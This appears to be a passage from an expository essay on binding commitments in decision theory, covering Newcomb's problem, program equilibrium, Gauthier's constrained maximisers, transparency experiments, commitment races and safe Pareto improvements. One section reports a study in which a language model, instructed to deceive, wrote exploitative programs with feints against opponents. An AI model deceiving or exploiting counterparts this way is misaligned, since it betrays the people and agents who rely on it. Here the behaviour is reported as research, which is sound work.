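The commitment has to bind, meaning the code the predictor reads must be the code that runs. If the agent could edit itself again between steps 2 and 3, a causal agent would switch back to two-boxing for the extra $1,000. The predictor's proof would still be correct, but it would be about a program that no longer exists. The predictor could prevent this by keeping the code and running its own copy at step 3. Otherwise, it has to prove that nobody, including the programmer, will edit the code in the meantime.

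The commitment also needs a proof that fits the predictor's budget. An agent doesn't have to give up its general intelligence for this. It can put a fixed rule in front of its old code:

```
def A(problem):
    if problem == NEWCOMB:
        return 1
    return old_agent(problem)
```

The program returns 1 before it reaches `old_agent`, so the proof doesn't need to cover what `old_agent` does, however complicated it is. The predictor only has to identify the whole program, which uses some of its budget, and follow two lines.

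Finally, the program must not let later reasoning change the choice. Suppose the agent replaces `return 1` with a rule that one-boxes unless it finds a better option first. If its search uses causal decision theory, it finds two-boxing. If the search is too weak to find anything, the agent one-boxes, but the predictor now has to prove that the search fails. That proof may not fit the budget, in which case the agent loses the million even though it would have one-boxed.

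A deposit can bind an agent without changing how it reasons. The agent deposits b dollars with a third party, who keeps the money if the agent two-boxes. If m is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000m and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000 − b. With a deposit of $1,001, one-boxing is worth $1 more for every m, so a causal agent one-boxes at step 3 and gets its deposit back. The agent can reconsider as often as it likes, but the predictor now has to follow its whole calculation, so the proof is probably longer than for a fixed rule.

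Levine lists contracts, treaties and audits as costly ways for people to make commitments credible. People need them because tone of voice and facial expression only partly reveal their intentions. Programs that show each other their code can do without such devices, but only if each can work out what the other's code does.

### Hitchhikers and constrained maximisers

Philosophers discussed the value of visible commitments before anyone wrote them as programs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver would take him home for a large reward, which Parfit could pay only on arrival. He supposes that he never does what would be worse for him, and that he can't lie convincingly. Once home, he would have no reason to pay. He knows this, and the driver can see it in his face, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

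The driver corresponds to the predictor, the ride to the million, and paying afterwards to leaving the $1,000 behind. Unlike Newcomb's chooser, who can't see into the opaque box, the hitchhiker already knows he has been rescued when he decides whether to pay. Paying therefore gives him no further evidence of the rescue, so evidential decision theory doesn't help him either. To get the ride, he needs to be someone who will pay even after he has been rescued, and the driver needs to be able to tell that he is.

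David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement*, published two years later, that such a disposition is in a person's own interest. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what serves it best at the time. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even if it could gain by cheating them. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

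His argument can be put in numbers with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population, s the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. All other meetings end in mutual defection. On average,

- a constrained maximiser gets 1 + 2rs − (1 − r)e
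- a straightforward maximiser gets 1 + 4re.

The first sum is larger when s/e > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). If half the population is constrained, two constrained maximisers must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as one of them is to be fooled. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must exceed 6.5, so when most people are cheats, a disposition to cooperate benefits only those who are good at identifying them.

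If the proof search is sound, e is 0, so a constrained maximiser does better whenever r and s are above 0, even if constrained maximisers are rare and usually fail to verify each other. Gauthier's case is therefore stronger for programs that demand proof than for people, provided that the search can find some proofs within its budget.

Binding oneself in advance can be valuable even when nobody is making predictions. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, describes an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she does better to eat any particular piece than to leave it, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she decides piece by piece,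 she eats them all and is expelled. If she can bind herself to stop at a large number, she can eat that many and stay in the Garden. The three philosophers conclude that Eve's reasoning about each piece is sound, and that the ability to bind oneself can save perfectly rational agents from certain loss.

That conclusion fits the two-boxers' reply that becoming a one-boxer can be rational even if one-boxing later is not. Parfit supports this reply with a case he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier denied that constrained maximisation is analogous to this case.

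How much the reply matters depends on how the agent binds itself. An agent that has deposited $1,001 has a reason to one-box that causal decision theory accepts, so even a two-boxer would call its later act rational. An agent that has turned itself into `return 1` doesn't deliberate at step 3, so it can't deliberate badly. The reply applies most clearly to an agent that can still reason about the boxes, sees that it would gain $1,000 by taking both, and leaves the money anyway. Gauthier had people like this in mind. They are also the hardest to verify, because a proof about them has to cover the reasoning they decline to act on.

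### Program equilibrium

When both sides can commit, each has to choose its program with the other's in mind. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined an equilibrium for this situation. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move in an ordinary game. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of stability in game theory, in which players choose programs instead of moves.

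In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as they would be if neither could read the other's code. Two copies of DUPOC with large enough budgets are also in equilibrium, but they cooperate, so with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, that program either cooperates, which brings the player at most 3, or defects, in which case DUPOC also defects and the player gets 1. DUPOC's commitment works because it is conditional. A program that always cooperates is just as binding and easier to prove things about, but it gives the other player no reason to cooperate.

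Commitments of this kind can support many other outcomes. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, they yield a "folk theorem" for games played only once. Any combination of payoffs that the players can reach is then stable if it gives each player at least what that player could secure against hostile opponents. Similar theorems apply to repeated games, where players can punish a defection in the next round, whereas here the punishment is already in the code. But the theorem includes lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones, and it doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

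### When players can change their behaviour without being noticed

All this depends on a program's response changing when the other program's behaviour changes. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues, mentioned in an earlier section, shows that only the original game's equilibria remain if both players have undetectable deviations. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and play moves a and b. For any other move x, the first player can, by assumption, submit a program that plays x but looks the same to the second program, which therefore still plays b. If x gave the first player a higher payoff than a against b, the first player would gain by switching, and the programs would not be in equilibrium. So a must be a best reply to b. By the same argument, b is a best reply to a, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, players can reach every such equilibrium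 between fixed moves by submitting programs that always make those moves.

The first half of the argument requires only that one player, the agent, can deviate undetectably. The agent's move must then be a best reply, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only best reply is to defect, so cooperation fails however honest the other player is.

Duclaux and colleagues also show that if a player has undetectable deviations, every set of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each move. With two moves and eight programs, each set has at least two programs, so the other player can receive at most four different signals. If it receives eight, one for each program, it can detect every deviation.

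Between these extremes, they ran experiments on how much information cooperation requires. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect, with payoffs of 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. When each program could see exactly which program it faced, the equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperated, and in the second, both always defected. The third was a single equilibrium in which players chose among three programs at random, cooperated with each other 11 times in 18 and got 1.5 on average. A fully cooperative equilibrium required each player to use DUPOC with probability at least 1/9.

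To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated *replicator dynamics*, in which a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the population average. Starting from random mixtures of the eight programs, every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it shared the population with programs that cooperate more readily. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

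They then gave each program a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of the opponent's code. The program cooperated if the opponents it would normally cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, a measure of its caution. Transparency t ran from 0, where the probabilities gave no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identified it exactly. In one series, programs were easier to confuse with each other if they behaved alike, and in another if their code looked alike. The researchers tried 101 levels of transparency and nine of caution.

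Cooperation appeared abruptly as t increased. With α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs, with α = 0.5, needed less information. Their threshold was 0.14 when the signal reflected behaviour and 0.07 when it reflected the text of the code. Programs with α = 1, which cooperate only if they are certain, needed full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

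These thresholds apply to a fixed list of eight programs. The experiment didn't allow anyone to add a program that looks like a cooperator but defects, which is the kind of program the theorem on undetectable deviations covers. If agents could write such programs, cooperation would presumably require more transparency. The results also assume that DUPOC can't prove within its budget that certain other searches fail. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

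Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, find an exact threshold in a model without proofs. Each player sets a number θ and cooperates with a probability that rises with its own θ plus γ times the other player's. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's setting. Both players start near a 50% chance of cooperating and repeatedly adjust their own θ in whichever direction raises their own payoff. They move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

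(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

and towards defection if it is smaller. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. If both players have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, it is only 0.001.

In this model the players can't switch off the coupling, so they are never tempted to look responsive and then defect. Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn the coupling along with everything else. Networks that started above the threshold reached high joint payoffs, but those that started with no coupling did not reliably find it, even though they could represent it. Selfish learners may therefore fail to discover a commitment that would benefit them all.

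### Programs written by language models

Researchers who understood the theory wrote all the programs described so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instead had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for two games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

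Each match lasted ten stages. At every stage, both players submitted a new Python program, which could read the opponent's program while running. Before writing the next one, each player saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers gave the model one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where that helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

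All three types earned most against the cooperative type, so cooperators lost to the others, but only a moderate amount. Instructions to deceive brought little advantage. According to a second model, GPT-4o, which judged the tactics, the cooperative players mostly wrote defences against their opponents' last program, while the deceptive players attempted the most exploitation and were the only ones to use feints much.

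The programs read their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The players still took their opponents into account, since GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of their later programs as developed independently of the opponent. But they now adapted between stages, and their programs reacted to the opponent's moves instead of its source. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the code became simpler as players settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. This works because a program can punish defection in the next round. Newcomb's problem has no next round, so these results are weak evidence about whether the model would have written a provable commitment if it had needed one.

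Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also fed the average payoffs into replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. They suggest that reciprocity is harder to write for the Coin Game because a program also has to reason about positions and movement.

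They did no formal verification, and they leave open whether code from language models can meet machine-checked standards. In their separate test of how well models predict what a program will do, asking models to reason step by step made them much more accurate. Mistral Small, one of the weaker models, improved from 40% to 80%. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict than deterministic ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

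### What a commitment gives up

A fixed rule can't adapt to circumstances its author didn't foresee. An agent that has become `return 1` gets the million in the usual problem. But if somebody puts $2,000,000 in the open box instead of $1,000, the agent still takes only the opaque box and ends up $1,000,000 poorer than a two-boxer. One extra line of code could make it two-box whenever the open box holds more than the opaque one might. To handle every change sensibly, however, it would have to keep using much of its original reasoning to decide, and each addition makes the proof longer. Policy selection, described earlier, involves a similar tradeoff between deciding early and knowing enough.

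An agent can also be worse off when others can prove what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a second threat against the share-trading agent. A researcher who has the agent's source code builds a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus activates after a day unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. A causal agent would pay once the virus was released, because it would lose less by paying, so the researcher can blackmail it. An agent that has modified itself to refuse is safe, because the researcher can see that the plan would fail.

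Suppose this researcher insisted on a proof that the agent would pay before making a threat. An agent that would give in would then also be safe if its code were too tangled for anyone to prove it. Obscure code protects an agent from this kind of blackmailer, but it forfeits the reward from a Newcomb predictor that requires proof of one-boxing. An agent that expects to meet both would benefit from being provable in some respects and opaque in others, which is difficult if both read the same source code.

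The refusing agent is safe only because the researcher reads its code before acting. If the researcher had already committed to releasing the virus on anyone who doesn't pay, regardless of their code, refusing would cost the agent $150 million or more. The side that commits first can leave the other to adjust to that commitment.

### The race to commit first

A game that Slepnev described in 2011 shows this advantage. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. If they add up to more, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can simulate the human completely and then writes the number that earns it the most. The human reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and answer it with a 1, since $1 is better than nothing. The human therefore writes 9, and the agent gets only $1 even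 though it predicted the human's choice.

The table gives the payoffs for three simple programs, with the row player's first. The simulator runs its opponent and outputs a demand for whatever is left.

| | Always writes 9 | Always writes 5 | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 9 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| Always writes 5 | $0, $0 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| Simulator | $1, $9 | $5, $5 | No result |

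When two agents simulate each other, neither gets a result because each waits for the other's number. Against a committed opponent, a simulating agent always makes the best reply, which makes it easy to exploit. A human opponent only needs to know that the agent will adjust. The chooser's commitment also determines what the predictor does in Newcomb's problem, but there the predictor has no money to lose.

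If one side can gain by committing, so can the other. Daniel Kokotajlo called the result a *commitment race* in a 2019 essay. Agents that care about consequences want to commit as early as possible, before their rivals do. They may even want to commit before thinking carefully, because further thought might reveal that a rival has already committed, and then their best option would be to give in. Such hasty commitments can be disastrous. If both players in Slepnev's game bind themselves to 9, neither can back down and both get nothing.

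The race could cost players most of their earnings. Suppose a population contains only simulators and programs that always write 9, and that two simulators who meet agree on 5 each. Let x be the share that always writes 9. Such a program earns 9(1 − x) on average, and a simulator earns x + 5(1 − x). Always writing 9 earns more until x reaches 0.8, so each simulator who switches before then profits. At 0.8, everyone averages $1.80, compared with $5 in a population of simulators alone, and in 64% of meetings neither side gets anything.

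A conditional commitment can make extortion less attractive. A program could write 5 against anyone who asks for 5 or less and refuse everyone else by writing 10. An opponent who reads this code has no reason to write 9. A milder version responds to a 9 by writing 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise refusing, so the extortionist averages $4.95, slightly less than it would get by writing 5. Against an opponent who is committed to 9 and can't change, the milder program earns an average of 55 cents instead of nothing.

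How well this works depends on how many others do the same. Suppose a share y of the population refuses outright, and the rest are simulators. Writing 9 earns 9(1 − y), which drops below the $5 from a fair demand once y is above 4/9, or about 44%. The milder version is more lenient to each extortionist, so writing 9 earns 4.95y + 9(1 − y), and almost 99% of the population has to adopt it before extortion stops paying.

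Conditional commitments do not end the race, because players may disagree about what is fair. If one refuses to accept less than 6 and the other less than 5, they get nothing, although neither is trying to extort anything. A conditional commitment also deters only players who read it before they bind themselves, so a player who commits blindly to 9 still does damage. The commitment must also be provable. If a program gives a fair answer unless it can prove that the other side is greedy, the other side may be unable to prove that the answer will be fair, as happens when DUPOC faces CUPOD.

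Another approach is to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on *safe Pareto improvements*, in which the people who send agents into a game change the agents' options and incentives beforehand so that none of these people ends up worse off, however the agents would have played. In Slepnev's game, they could arrange for each side to get $1 instead of nothing after a clash, while instructing their programs to bargain as if a clash still paid nothing. The programs would then make the same demands, but each side would lose less in a clash. Each side has to be sure that the other's program follows the instruction, because a program that took the dollar into account would have less to lose by demanding more.
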